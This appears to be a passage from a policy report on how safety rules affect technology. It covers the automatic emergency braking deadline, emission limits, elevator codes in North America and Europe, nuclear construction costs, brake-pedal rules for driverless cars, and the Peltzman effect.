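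The industry's main trade group sued over the automatic emergency braking rule in January 2025, calling it "practically impossible with available technology", Carrier Management (2025) reported. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had not consistently avoided contact at high speeds and in low light.

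Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that carmakers had already received more than five years. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time.

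The test results only weakly support a delay, because carmakers built the model year 2025 cars four years before they had to comply and had little reason to meet the standard early. Results from several model years would show whether the systems are improving quickly enough, and NHTSA has asked for more performance data. NHTSA had also planned the two-year delay before the announcement. The law firm Sidley noted in 2025, in *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, that the delay was already on the agency's agenda. That year NHTSA (2025) also postponed tougher braking tests in its consumer ratings by one model year, which weakened another reason for carmakers to improve early.

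If NHTSA's estimate is right and no cars met the standard early, two model years of cars without compliant systems would lead to about 720 more deaths over the time those cars are in use. Unreliable systems could also cause deaths, as the truck brakes showed, and NHTSA is asking for evidence on false braking. So far, the voluntary commitment has put a modest device in nearly every new car about seven years before the rule's original deadline. The rule requires a much better device, which carmakers have not yet delivered.

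### Why the catalytic converter worked

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by model year 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could stop car production. A catalytic converter passes exhaust over a thin layer of metals such as platinum, which help convert the pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. The idea was old, but nobody had made a converter that could last for years under an ordinary car.

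Chemical and materials companies had a strong incentive to solve the problem because they would profit if the limits stood. Engelhard and Johnson Matthey developed catalysts, and Corning developed a ceramic honeycomb to hold them. Regulators therefore did not have to rely only on carmakers for evidence about what was possible. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Railroads had no comparable help in finding radio frequencies.

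The law let the EPA suspend the limits for one year. The agency refused to do so in 1972, but a court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the suspension and set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. The interim limits were still tight enough that most manufacturers chose converters, and roughly 85% of model year 1975 cars had them. Congress later postponed the full limits again, so carmakers did not have to meet the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980 or the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, years later than the law had first required. Congress also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit.

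Trucks also had competing suppliers and postponements, so these alone cannot explain the difference. Cars had better tests. A technician ran a car through a fixed driving cycle on rollers and measured its emissions in grams per mile, and manufacturers had to show that the controls would last 50,000 miles. The truck test measured how a new vehicle stopped on a track, and NHTSA defined the track's grip with a reference tyre that was no longer in production. The test did not check whether the antilock system would still work months later. Failure also mattered less in a car, because a broken converter raised its emissions, while a broken antilock system could make a truck harder to control.

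### Lead time, phase-in and review

The length of the lead time does not explain which rules worked.

| Rule | Lead time | Equipment when the rule was made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limits, 1970 | about 4 years | prototypes | converters on most cars on time, full limits years late |
| Truck antilock brakes, 1971 | 4 years, after postponements | little service on trucks | court struck the rule down in 1978 |
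| Truck antilock brakes, 1995 | 2 years for tractors | proven in fleet trials | took effect on time |
| Positive Train Control, 2008 | 7 years | in service on a few lines | finished after 12 years |
| Automatic braking, 2024 | 5 years | basic versions common | NHTSA has proposed 2 more years |

Two years was enough time in 1995 because NHTSA had already tried the equipment in ordinary fleets. Railroads needed more than seven years because they still had to design a common system and find radio frequencies for it. A regulator choosing a deadline could therefore learn more from evidence of everyday use than from the deadlines in earlier rules.

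A phase-in limits the harm if that evidence is misleading. FMVSS 121 applied to every new air-braked truck at once. Starting with a tenth of each manufacturer's trucks would have revealed the same faults with far fewer dangerous vehicles on the road. Phase-ins work less well for equipment that must operate together, because a partly equipped fleet gets little benefit. Railroads could, however, switch on Positive Train Control one line at a time.

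Regulators can also require easier tests first and harder ones later. In 2023 NHTSA proposed an extra year for the hardest pedestrian tests in the dark, but the final rule set one date for all the requirements. The new proposal would therefore delay the easy requirements along with the hard ones. NHTSA could instead require every car to match what most cars already do, and give manufacturers until 2031 to meet the requirements for highway speeds and darkness.

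Review clauses let a regulator change the timetable when equipment is late, but firms that expect an extension have less reason to invest, and those that prepared on time lose money. The Ninth Circuit said that NHTSA must revise its timetable when manufacturers can show that they need more time. Congress went further in 2015 by giving the final two years of the extension only to railroads that had already installed their hardware. Between 1898 and 1900, the ICC postponed the deadlines for couplers and brakes because the railroads were short of money, not because they were waiting for a device that worked.

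The EPA's interim limits are the most useful model, because carmakers had to install better emission controls while they worked on meeting the full limits. NHTSA has not announced an interim requirement for automatic braking, so until the new deadline, FMVSS 127 would allow carmakers to sell cars without it.

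## Did elevator codes slow down better elevators?

The truck brake rule of the 1970s failed because it came before the equipment was ready. Elevator codes can cause the opposite problem by staying in force after engineers have designed better equipment than the codes describe. In the 1990s, manufacturers began selling elevators in Europe that need no separate machine room. The American national code had no rules for this type until 2005, and in 2026 California was still revising its own code to accommodate it.

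### The basic safety devices

Most electric elevators hang from steel ropes that pass over a grooved wheel and down to a counterweight. A motor turns the wheel, which moves the ropes by friction.

Safeties are clamps on the car that grip the steel rails on either side of the shaft if the car descends too fast. The governor that triggers them is a wheel with its own loop of rope, which moves with the car. Above a set speed, weights on the wheel swing outwards and jam the rope. As the car keeps descending, the stopped rope pulls a lever on the car, which closes the safeties on the rails. Interlocks keep each landing door locked unless the car is there, and stop the car from leaving until the door has locked again. Buffers, which are springs or oil-filled cylinders at the bottom of the shaft, cushion a car that travels too far down.

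Elisha Otis demonstrated an early safety device at a fair in New York in 1854. The tension of the rope held a spring bent, and if the rope broke, the spring pushed catches into notches along the rails. The device did nothing if the car ran too fast while the rope held, which is why later elevators have governors. Smith (2024), in *Elevators*, calls the popular story that Otis cut the rope before a crowd mostly apocryphal and traces it to 1911, when Otis's son wanted to celebrate his father's centenary. Otis's firm was a minor one in the 1850s, and inventors in several countries were improving elevators independently.

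### Did the early codes lead or follow?

Elevator makers had a commercial reason to fit safety devices, because people would not ride in a car they expected to fall. Manhattan had 10,000 passenger elevators by 1914, seven years before the first edition of the national code. Smith describes nineteenth-century regulation as voluntary guidelines and manufacturers' own inspections, which cities such as New York, Boston and San Francisco turned into binding law in the 1910s.

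Some cities acted earlier. According to *Elevator Maintenance and Inspection*, Elevator World's history of the early codes, Chicago created the post of elevator inspector in January 1879 and ordered inspections every six months. Philadelphia appointed inspectors in 1894. Both ordinances dealt mainly with shafts and doors, and Chicago's did not require anyone to examine the ropes or safeties. Building owners probably needed the most pressure to make shafts and doors safe. A hotel had to convince its guests that the car would not fall, but a warehouse owner lost little when a worker stepped through an open door into the shaft, just as railroads lost little when a brakeman was crushed between cars.

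German rules went further. In 1893 Berlin set safety margins for ropes and limits on speed. In 1899 Prussia required each safety device to grip before the car fell 25 centimetres, in a test with the car fully loaded and running at its maximum speed. These rules could push weaker manufacturers to match better ones, but they covered devices already on the market.

American manufacturers wrote the first national elevator code, which their association adopted in October 1917. It covered 63 topics, including locks for landing doors. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published another code, A17.1, in January 1921, with help from manufacturers, insurers and regulators. The national codes therefore mostly followed the practice of leading firms. A17.1 had no legal force until a city or state adopted it, and local laws then probably extended that practice to owners who would have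 bought something cheaper. No national agency counted elevators with interlocks the way the ICC counted couplers, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The codes may also have helped buildings do without elevator operators. An operator drove the car, lined it up with the floor and watched the doors. Passengers can't be relied on to check the doors, so an automatic elevator needs interlocks, and the 1921 code called for owners to have them inspected every three months in passenger elevators. But push-button elevators had been running in small buildings since the 1890s, and most large office buildings kept their operators until the 1950s or later, when automatic controls could handle rush-hour crowds. Interlocks made the change possible, but its timing seems to have depended on labour costs and better controls.

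### The elevator without a machine room

For most of the twentieth century, an electric elevator had its motor, governor and controller (the electrical equipment that directs the motor) in a room above the shaft. Because the shaft had to extend past the top floor, this room was usually in a small, expensive structure on the roof. Developers of low buildings often avoided that structure by choosing a hydraulic elevator, in which pumped oil drives a piston that lifts the car, because its machine room can go almost anywhere.

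From about the 1980s, engineers in Europe and then Japan learned to shrink and move these parts. In a machine-room-less elevator, the motor sits inside the shaft and the controller can fit into the frame of a landing door. The Finnish company Kone launched its version, the MonoSpace, in 1996, and the other major manufacturers introduced similar models in Europe that decade. These elevators saved space and used less energy.

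New York City began a pilot programme for the new type in 2001, and ASME added rules for it in a 2005 supplement to A17.1, about nine years after Kone's launch. Smith reports that the type has since become the most common in new low- and mid-rise American buildings, though its share is still smaller than in Europe and Asia. Buyers' preferences may explain part of that gap, since hydraulic elevators remain popular in North America and cost slightly less to install.

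The old code could block the new design without mentioning it. Suppose a developer in 2000 wanted a machine-room-less elevator in a five-storey building. The local code specified what a machine room must be like. In California, for example, *Section 3120.1* of the Code of Regulations required machine rooms for elevators contracted between 1998 and 2008 to comply with a section of the 1996 edition of A17.1. Such rules covered things such as access, lighting, headroom and clear space around electrical equipment, so that mechanics could work safely. An inspector who found no machine room would have to fail the elevator, even if a mechanic could have worked just as safely some other way.

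The developer could then apply for a variance, an official exemption for a particular installation. The application took time and might fail, so a developer in a hurry would choose an elevator that needed no exemption. With few sales, a manufacturer had less reason to pay for American certification, and the committee that wrote the code had little American experience to go on. Even after the committee changed the code, each state or city had to adopt the new edition.

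Europe avoided much of this delay because manufacturers did not have to wait for the standard to change. Under a European directive of 1995, they could show an independent certification body that a design met general safety requirements even where it departed from the standard. The main European elevator standard, EN 81, was not amended to cover machinery outside a machine room until 2004, a year before the American supplement, although Smith writes that European codes adapted quickly.

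### California's long wait

California's current code dates from 2008 and is based partly on the 2004 edition of the national code, A17.1, which was published just before the supplement on machine-room-less elevators. California's *Labor Code section 7323* requires the state's safety agency to propose an update within nine months of each revision to the national code. ASME has revised that code seven times since 2004, and California has adopted none of the seven editions. The count includes the 2025 edition, which Elevator World's *NEII Provides Code Development Update* describes as final. Officials have been trying to update California's code since 2014, according to Elevator World's *California Proposed Elevator Code Changes*, written by a critic of the plans.

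The latest attempt, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Revisions to the Elevator Safety Orders* (2026), would adopt most of the 2019 edition with many changes. The board held a hearing on 18 June 2026, when the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Elevator Safety Orders* (2026) page gave no effective date. The proposal includes rules for machine-room-less elevators, which the board expects to reduce the number of variance applications. Californians can already install these elevators through variances, so the old code has made them slower and more troublesome to build but has not kept them out. The new rules would let a building omit the rooftop structure but would still require a dedicated room for the controller.

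The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's reasons concern mechanics more than passengers. When the motor is in the shaft, a mechanic often works on it from the roof of the car, and can fall or be crushed if the car moves. The board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* argues that adopting the national code unchanged would weaken existing protections, and that mechanics may neglect equipment they cannot easily reach.

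Smith objects that nobody has presented data showing that California is safer than other states or Europe. The complaint is fair, but such data would be hard to collect. Seventy-four American elevator and escalator workers died on the job from 2003 to 2020, or about four a year. California has roughly a sixth of the country's elevators, so at the national rate it would have six or seven deaths in a decade. If its rules cut that in half, the difference of about three deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance.

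Variances have also exposed a bad design. One California elevator used ropes of aramid, a strong synthetic fibre, under a temporary experimental variance, and the ropes separated completely. The board then required owners to switch to steel ropes on every elevator that had aramid ropes under a permanent variance, and the 2026 proposal would ban aramid ropes. A nationwide approval might have put them in far more buildings before anyone learned that they wore badly. NHTSA gained the same advantage from its trial of 200 tractors before the second truck brake rule.

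### Nearly a hundred codes

A17.1 changes every three years, but nearly 100 states, provinces, cities and special authorities in the United States and Canada each decide when to adopt a new edition. Only a few adopt new editions automatically. Smith found editions up to 20 years apart in force at once, with Pennsylvania still using the 2000 edition. Many places also add rules of their own or delete some of the code's. In Illinois, the state elevator board failed nine times in a row to gather enough members for a meeting.

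The position has improved. Brinkman and Grone of National Elevator Industry, Inc. (NEII), the manufacturers' trade group, report in *An Industry Evolving and United* that 35 states were no more than one edition behind by August 2023. They still describe the number of local deviations as "stubbornly high".

Changing the national code is sometimes not enough to get a new method adopted. Every five years, North American inspectors traditionally have mechanics load the car with weights, sometimes several tons, and trigger the brakes and safeties. In the 1990s German inspection firms began testing empty cars instead. Sensors measure the forces when the brakes engage, and a computer calculates how a full car would behave. This spares the equipment some wear and gives more detailed results. A17.1 has allowed the method since 2013, but only where the local authority agrees, and most large American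 cities and states have not agreed.

In this case, the national code already allowed the better method, but local boards held it back. Smith quotes an Illinois board member who asked whether the state wanted to be "a test state for the Midwest". When a colleague pointed out that Ontario already accepted the method, the member replied that Illinois was not in Canada. Jobs were also at stake, since the union contract requires two mechanics when a test uses weights. The manufacturers' group estimated that the second mechanic costs about $1,000 per test.

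### Two ways to approve a new design

In 2007, ASME tried to solve the problem of unforeseen designs with a second, performance-based code, A17.7. A manufacturer whose design departs from some details of A17.1 can show an accredited certification body that the design is safe, and the body issues a certificate. In principle, this would have let machine-room-less elevators onto the market without a new clause in A17.1 or a separate variance for each building.

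Local authorities have been slow to accept these certificates. California's 2026 proposal excludes A17.7. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board says the A17.7 process limits an authority's ability to judge designs independently, and that the board's own variances have worked well. A certificate valid in only some states is worth much less to a manufacturer that wants to sell one model nationwide.

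In the European Union, a certificate from one approved organisation, called a notified body, lets a manufacturer sell in every member country. Governments there began removing technical barriers to the elevator trade in 1969. According to Brinkman's *Up to Code*, the committee that wrote the European elevator standard, EN 81, first met in January 1972 and published the first part five years later. Most of the world now uses EN 81 or its international version, ISO 8100. The United States, Canada and Japan are the main exceptions.

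EN 81 is partly prescriptive. For example, it specifies that a small area of a landing door must withstand a force of 1,000 newtons, while A17.1 requires 2,500. Brinkman thinks the lack of a single worldwide code has held back technology that could make elevators safer and more reliable. His employers would gain from selling the same product everywhere, but the history of the machine-room-less elevator supports his view.

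### What separate codes cost

Smith collected price quotes for seven elevators in buildings of four to six storeys. Kone's MonoSpace 300 DX cost about $49,000 in Lombardy and $158,000 in New York, adjusted for inflation and differences in the cost of living. He concludes that new elevators cost at least three times as much in North America as in Western Europe. The United States has about three elevators per 1,000 people, compared with 23 in Spain and 27 in Switzerland.

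Some of the extra cost comes from having a separate code, even where the rules are similar. More than three quarters of the rules in different countries' standards already matched in the 1980s. A part that meets both codes still needs separate certification for North America, where a little over a million elevators are in use, while European certification gives access to markets with well over ten million. Many firms don't seek North American certification. The German manufacturer Wittur offers more than 20 landing doors and related items on its European website, and at least two thirds of them are missing from its North American site.

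The codes can't explain most of the price gap, though, and Smith doesn't claim that they do. He calls labour the largest single cost, and installation takes about twice as long in America, partly because the union contract restricts factory assembly. The New York elevator also carried about twice the weight of the Italian one, because building and accessibility rules require larger cabins. Smith's *Elevators Executive Summary* estimates that European cabin sizes would cut American prices by 13% to 44%. Even a 44% cut would leave the New York elevator at about $88,000, well above the Italian price. Zoning rules and a preference for detached houses also mean that fewer American buildings would have an elevator, whatever the price.

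Smith finds that the distinctive North American rules have had no measurable effect on the safety of passengers or workers, but the data are too limited to rule out an effect. So few passengers die that the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot estimate the number from its sample of hospitals, and Europe and America define injuries differently. The data on workers are slightly better. About four American elevator workers die each year per million elevators. A European trade association counted nearly a dozen deaths a year among elevator workers in 24 countries. If those countries had most of Europe's 6.5 million elevators, the European rate was about half the American one. But American construction work is more dangerous than European construction work, so the codes may have little to do with the difference.

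Smith runs the Center for Building in North America, which campaigns for reform, and much of his evidence comes from around 100 off-the-record interviews. His price comparison would hold even with large errors, and the dates for machine-room-less elevators don't depend on his opinions. There is more reason to doubt his claim that the codes bring no safety benefit.

A detailed code can spread a new device quickly, whether or not it is worth the money, and North American codes have required some devices before Europe did. If the brake fails on a nearly empty car, the heavier counterweight may pull it upwards at speed, and traditional safeties grip only when the car is going down. A17.1 required protection against upward overspeed and unintended movement, and the European standard later strengthened its own rules partly to match, according to IAEC's *Should ASME A17.1/CSA B44 “Converge” with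 ISO 8100?* (2018), a position paper from an association of elevator consultants. American codes have also begun requiring screens and cameras so that deaf passengers can call for help, while European codes do not require them. Smith puts the cost at about $5,000 for each new elevator, plus monthly fees, and could find no serious incident that the equipment would have prevented.

### The case against a single code

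IAEC opposes treating the European standard as equivalent to A17.1, partly because of who would write the rules. In 2018, the United States and Canada had two votes on the international committee, while the European Union had 28. Manufacturers also dominate that committee, whereas ASME limits any one interest group to a third of its own. IAEC also says that the international committee planned to reconcile the different codes rule by rule, but decided in 2015 to copy the European standard.

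IAEC's criticism of private certification is more relevant to safety. A manufacturer rejected by one notified body can try another, and IAEC says this happens but doesn't say how often. It also says that A17.7 has led to uneven quality, and that faults in some products were found only after people had started using them. The first truck antilock brakes had a similar problem, and it is a risk of any system that lets designs reach the market before many experts have examined them.

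The consultants' other main argument, that European equipment has no safety record in North America, is less persuasive. Mechanics and passengers have used such equipment in Europe for decades, and IAEC does not explain which "societal and equipment differences" would make it more dangerous in Ohio than in Germany. Requiring a North American record would also be circular, because European equipment cannot build one until it is allowed.

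### France's compulsory retrofits

New elevator codes usually apply only to new installations, so old elevators can run for decades without devices that the current rules require. California, for example, generally holds each elevator to the rules in force at the time of its contract. A French law of July 2003, by contrast, made owners bring existing elevators up to newer safety standards in stages and have them inspected every five years.

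The work was expensive. One social housing operator in Paris estimated that modernising about 450 elevators would cost just over €18 million, or about €40,000 each, according to a 2010 city report that Smith cites.

California may be moving slightly towards the French approach. Its 2026 proposal would require annual tests of elevators from before 1998 for the first time. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board estimates that this would cost private owners $15 million a year.

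## Do safety rules slow the technology that has to carry the equipment?

A rule can spread a safety device and still leave people with fewer of the machines that carry it. North America's separate elevator codes are one reason that elevators cost more there than in Western Europe, and changing safety requirements raised the cost of American nuclear plants during construction. A rule can also lead people to use a machine more by making it less dangerous. Air brakes, for example, let railroads run heavier and faster trains.

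### Cost against confidence

Suppose a rule adds a $300 device to every new car. A buyer expects accidents to cost $2,000 over the car's life, and the device would prevent a fifth of that, or $400. The buyer comes out $100 ahead, so sales should rise slightly. But if half of the harm falls on people outside the car, the buyer counts only $200 of the benefit. Sales then fall as they would after a $100 price increase, although society still gains $100.

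Some devices also make the host technology more useful. If a better brake lets a railroad run longer trains, the revenue from the extra freight offsets some of the brake's cost. A device speeds up adoption of its host when the safety that buyers notice and the extra usefulness are together worth more to them than the device costs.

Manufacturers can sell some safety devices without a rule, as Westinghouse sold air brakes for passenger trains. A rule is more useful when customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Careful manufacturers then struggle to charge more for safety, and an accident caused by a careless manufacturer can scare customers away from the careful ones too.

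Federal safety standards probably reduce car sales only modestly. The equipment they cover makes up about 9% of the price of an average new car. If buyers placed no value on any of it, and each 1% rise in price cut sales by 1%, sales would be about 9% lower than without the equipment. The actual loss is probably smaller, because many buyers want airbags and seat belts, and manufacturers would have fitted some of the equipment anyway.

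### Heavier and faster trains

In his textbook on railroad construction, Webb wrote that fast passenger trains and very heavy freight trains would be "absolutely unsafe" without air brakes. He also considered the old link-and-pin coupler too weak for the heavy cars of his day. At the same braking force per ton, a train going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. Railroads using hand brakes had to add brakemen to get more braking force, while each car with air brakes added its own braking force.

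Webb gave an engineer's judgement and did not measure how much traffic the brakes made possible. Fishlow's low estimate of the brakes' effect on productivity suggests a real but limited gain. The evidence from Japan is closer to a measurement, since freight trains there grew much heavier around the time of the 1925 coupler change, though better locomotives may have contributed. In each case, the evidence is more about the effects of the device than the effects of the law.

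Price controls may have held American railroads back more than equipment rules did. Ellig and McLaughlin, in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, attribute about 89% of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the Staggers Act of 1980, which freed most rail rates. They argue that low profits under the old controls discouraged maintenance and slowed the adoption of safer technology. Their measure of regulation is crude, because it counts words such as "must" and "shall" and so weights a rule about ladders the same as one about brakes. But whatever the law requires, an industry that earns little will be slow to buy new trains and safety equipment.

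### Steam boilers

Steamboat passengers had good reason to fear boiler explosions, but they could not see whether a boiler's plates were too weak to hold the steam pressure. In 1838 Congress required owners to have their hulls and boilers inspected, but the law set no standard for the inspectors, and explosions continued. A stronger law in 1852 required water-pressure tests of boilers, capped the working pressure and made engineers and pilots on passenger steamboats obtain licences.

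These laws can't explain why steamboats first spread, since hundreds were already running by 1838. According to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Transportation Safety Regulations* (2024), federal involvement in railroads followed the earlier pattern in shipping, with subsidies first, then economic regulation, and finally safety rules "after the industries were mature". The 1852 law may have kept some passengers from giving up on steamboats, but railroads were taking river traffic at the same time, so passenger numbers alone can't show how much the law helped.

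Boiler codes on land also followed accidents. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers. ASME, which later wrote the elevator code, published a model boiler code in 1915 that other states could adopt. Manufacturers could then build one boiler for many states, just as railroads had wanted a single coupler. The code did not stop boilers from improving, since power companies used much higher steam pressures over the following decades, but engineers might have raised the pressure just as fast without it.

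The American Historical Association briefing names "fear or fare" as the two most important factors in the airline industry. Since 1978 the federal government has dealt mainly with fear, by certifying aircraft and airlines. This fits the idea that a trusted inspector supports demand, but the briefing also describes the regulators as a "tombstone" agency that acts only after people die.

### Changing the rules during construction

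People who think safety rules can stop a technology from spreading often point to American nuclear plants. Reactors take many years to build on site, so requirements can change during construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order design changes to unfinished plants, and it did so often after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites a 2016 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and completed later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. But this difference also reflects other changes, such as falling productivity.

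In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes of rising construction costs. They found that the cost of American plants per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled, whereas planners usually assumed it would fall by 1% to 10%. Even among plants of the same standard design, later ones cost more, and in three of the four designs studied the first plant was the cheapest.

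Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase in the cost of building the same reactor design. Not all of that 72% can be counted as the cost of safety rules, because the government database behind the figures attributes it to a mixture of new regulations, utilities' reactions to them, repeated work and poor morale.

To estimate the share due to safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction work, another 30% or so to research and design changes, and about 40% to other declines in workers' productivity. In one survey, for example, construction workers blamed missing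 materials and tools for 27% of their unproductive time. If a containment building's cost had risen from $100 million to $200 million, it would still have risen to about $170 million without the safety interference.

This estimate could be too low, because some of the design changes were also for safety. The newest design uses a steel shell five times as thick as before, partly so that the reactor can cool itself in an emergency without an operator. The researchers also had to judge each cause's contribution from patents, journal papers and worker surveys. The building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the whole plant's cost, so the result may not apply to the rest of the plant.

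A second estimate covers a whole plant. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared cost models of a well-run plant and a typical one, both entering service in 1987. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer to build. They attributed 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the extra time, or about three months, to the regulator. They attributed 41% of the extra cost to the design and management team, and 40% of the delay to equipment suppliers.

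The 22% attributed to the regulator assumes the regulator caused all the rework from unfinished designs, which may overstate its share. But the two plants presumably faced the same rules, so comparing them misses any cost the rules added to both. The comparison also leaves out delays before construction. Pielke calculates that, at 7% interest, each extra year of review adds about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion project.

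In both estimates, the direct effect of regulation accounts for well under half of the cost growth studied. Projects in Finland and France also ran far over budget under other regulators, so American rules are unlikely to be the sole cause.

The rules also had benefits. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) says American plants became safer when the government dismantled the industry-friendly arrangements in place since 1954. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* notes that some rules responded to accidents, such as a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but says nobody knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost. Accidents can also slow the technology. Pielke thinks Three Mile Island ended the political promotion of nuclear power for a generation, so looser rules might not have produced more reactors if they had led to another meltdown.

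The old licensing rules also did not fit new types of reactor, so designers had to ask for exemptions case by case. A new NRC rule that covers any type of reactor took effect in April 2026 and should remove much of that work, according to ConstructConnect, a construction news service.

### Rules written for a human driver

Makers of driverless cars have the same problem. FMVSS 135, the federal brake standard, sets stopping distances but also states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). A car without a brake pedal appears to fail the standard however quickly it stops. Regulators wrote this requirement when every car had a driver, so it probably placed no burden on manufacturers for decades.

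General Motors stopped work in 2024 on the Origin, a driverless vehicle without some of the usual controls. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, reported that uncertainty about the rules was part of the reason.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tried to certify its own vehicle in July 2022, although the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA ordered the company to explain the certification that September and closed the inquiry after granting an exemption for demonstrations. In July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox a commercial exemption from standards including those on brakes, lamps, rear visibility and crash protection. It did so on the legal ground that the standards would otherwise keep Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. The agency will still authorise operations in stages as the technology develops.

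Zoox's exemption covers up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), compared with 105 in its demonstration fleet. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives the figure as 2,500 over two years, but 2,500 is probably the yearly limit. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, and an exemption of this size would cover at most a quarter of that.

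On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanent pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. Instead of waiting for an exemption, it certified that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), partly to find out whether Tesla had simply decided that some standards did not apply. Tesla marked its entire answer as confidential.

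In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed never to have a human driver. Their brakes would still have to meet the same stopping distances (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). In tests, NHTSA would measure the distance from the moment the computer sends the braking command, instead of the moment a foot presses the pedal (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The parking brake would still have to hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes. NHTSA (2026) later gave the public another 30 days to comment.

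The brake proposal is one of several. Another (NHTSA, 2026) would drop windshield wiping and defrosting requirements for vehicles that no human will drive. The agency expects that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes these changes. It says it is developing a standard for how well the computer must drive, but has not yet set one. A car could therefore meet every brake requirement and still brake too late because its software missed a pedestrian.

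It is hard to say how much the old standards slowed driverless cars. Waymo, the industry leader, runs driverless taxis in several cities using cars with ordinary steering wheels and pedals. The rules mainly delayed vehicles designed without a driver's seat, which may be cheaper or roomier but are not necessary for driverless travel. Zoox waited four years between its own certification and permission to charge for rides, but it was also developing its software during that time.

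Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make a much larger claim in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). They blame Congress for failing to pass two 2017 bills that would have set national rules for driverless cars, and say that introducing the cars sooner would have saved many lives. They note that more than 278,000 people died in American traffic crashes from 2018 to 2024, but concede that the bills would not have prevented all of them.

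Even very rapid adoption of driverless cars would have prevented only a small share of traffic deaths. One million driverless cars would be about 0.35% of the 289 million light vehicles in the United States. If each drove five times as far as an ordinary car, they would account for less than 2% of travel. With 40,000 traffic deaths a year, they would save about 700 lives if they never had a fatal crash. Those lives matter a great deal, but the slow replacement of the fleet would have limited the gain far more than the pedal rule did.

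### Do drivers use up the extra safety?

A device can reach every car and still save fewer lives than expected if people drive less carefully once they have it. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that this happened after the federal government began requiring safety equipment in the 1960s. The equipment included seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. His explanation was that drivers took more risks because safer cars made accidents less harmful to them, so fewer people died inside cars but more died outside them.

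If a device reduces the chance of dying in a crash by a share e, and worse driving raises the number of crashes by a share k, occupant deaths change by a factor of (1 − e)(1 + k). They return to their old level when k equals e/(1 − e). Crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit to occupants of a belt that halves the risk, but a 25% rise would be enough for a set of devices that cuts the risk by a fifth. A smaller rise would return total deaths to their old level, because the equipment does not protect pedestrians. If a fifth of the people who die are outside cars, a rise of about 19% would cancel the gain from the same set of devices.

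Later researchers mostly rejected the idea that riskier driving fully offsets the benefits of safety devices. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which belts and other required designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the direct effects of the devices "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset.

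A partial offset remains plausible. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour, though they relied on national or other aggregate data. Such data make it hard to tell whether the drivers who took more risks were the ones with the safer cars. The economy, alcohol use and other factors also change traffic deaths from year to year, so researchers who adjust for them differently can reach different answers.

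Motor racing provides a cleaner but unusual test. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers win by going faster and know their cars very well, so we should expect a smaller response from ordinary drivers, who gain much less from speed and may not know whether their car has stability control.

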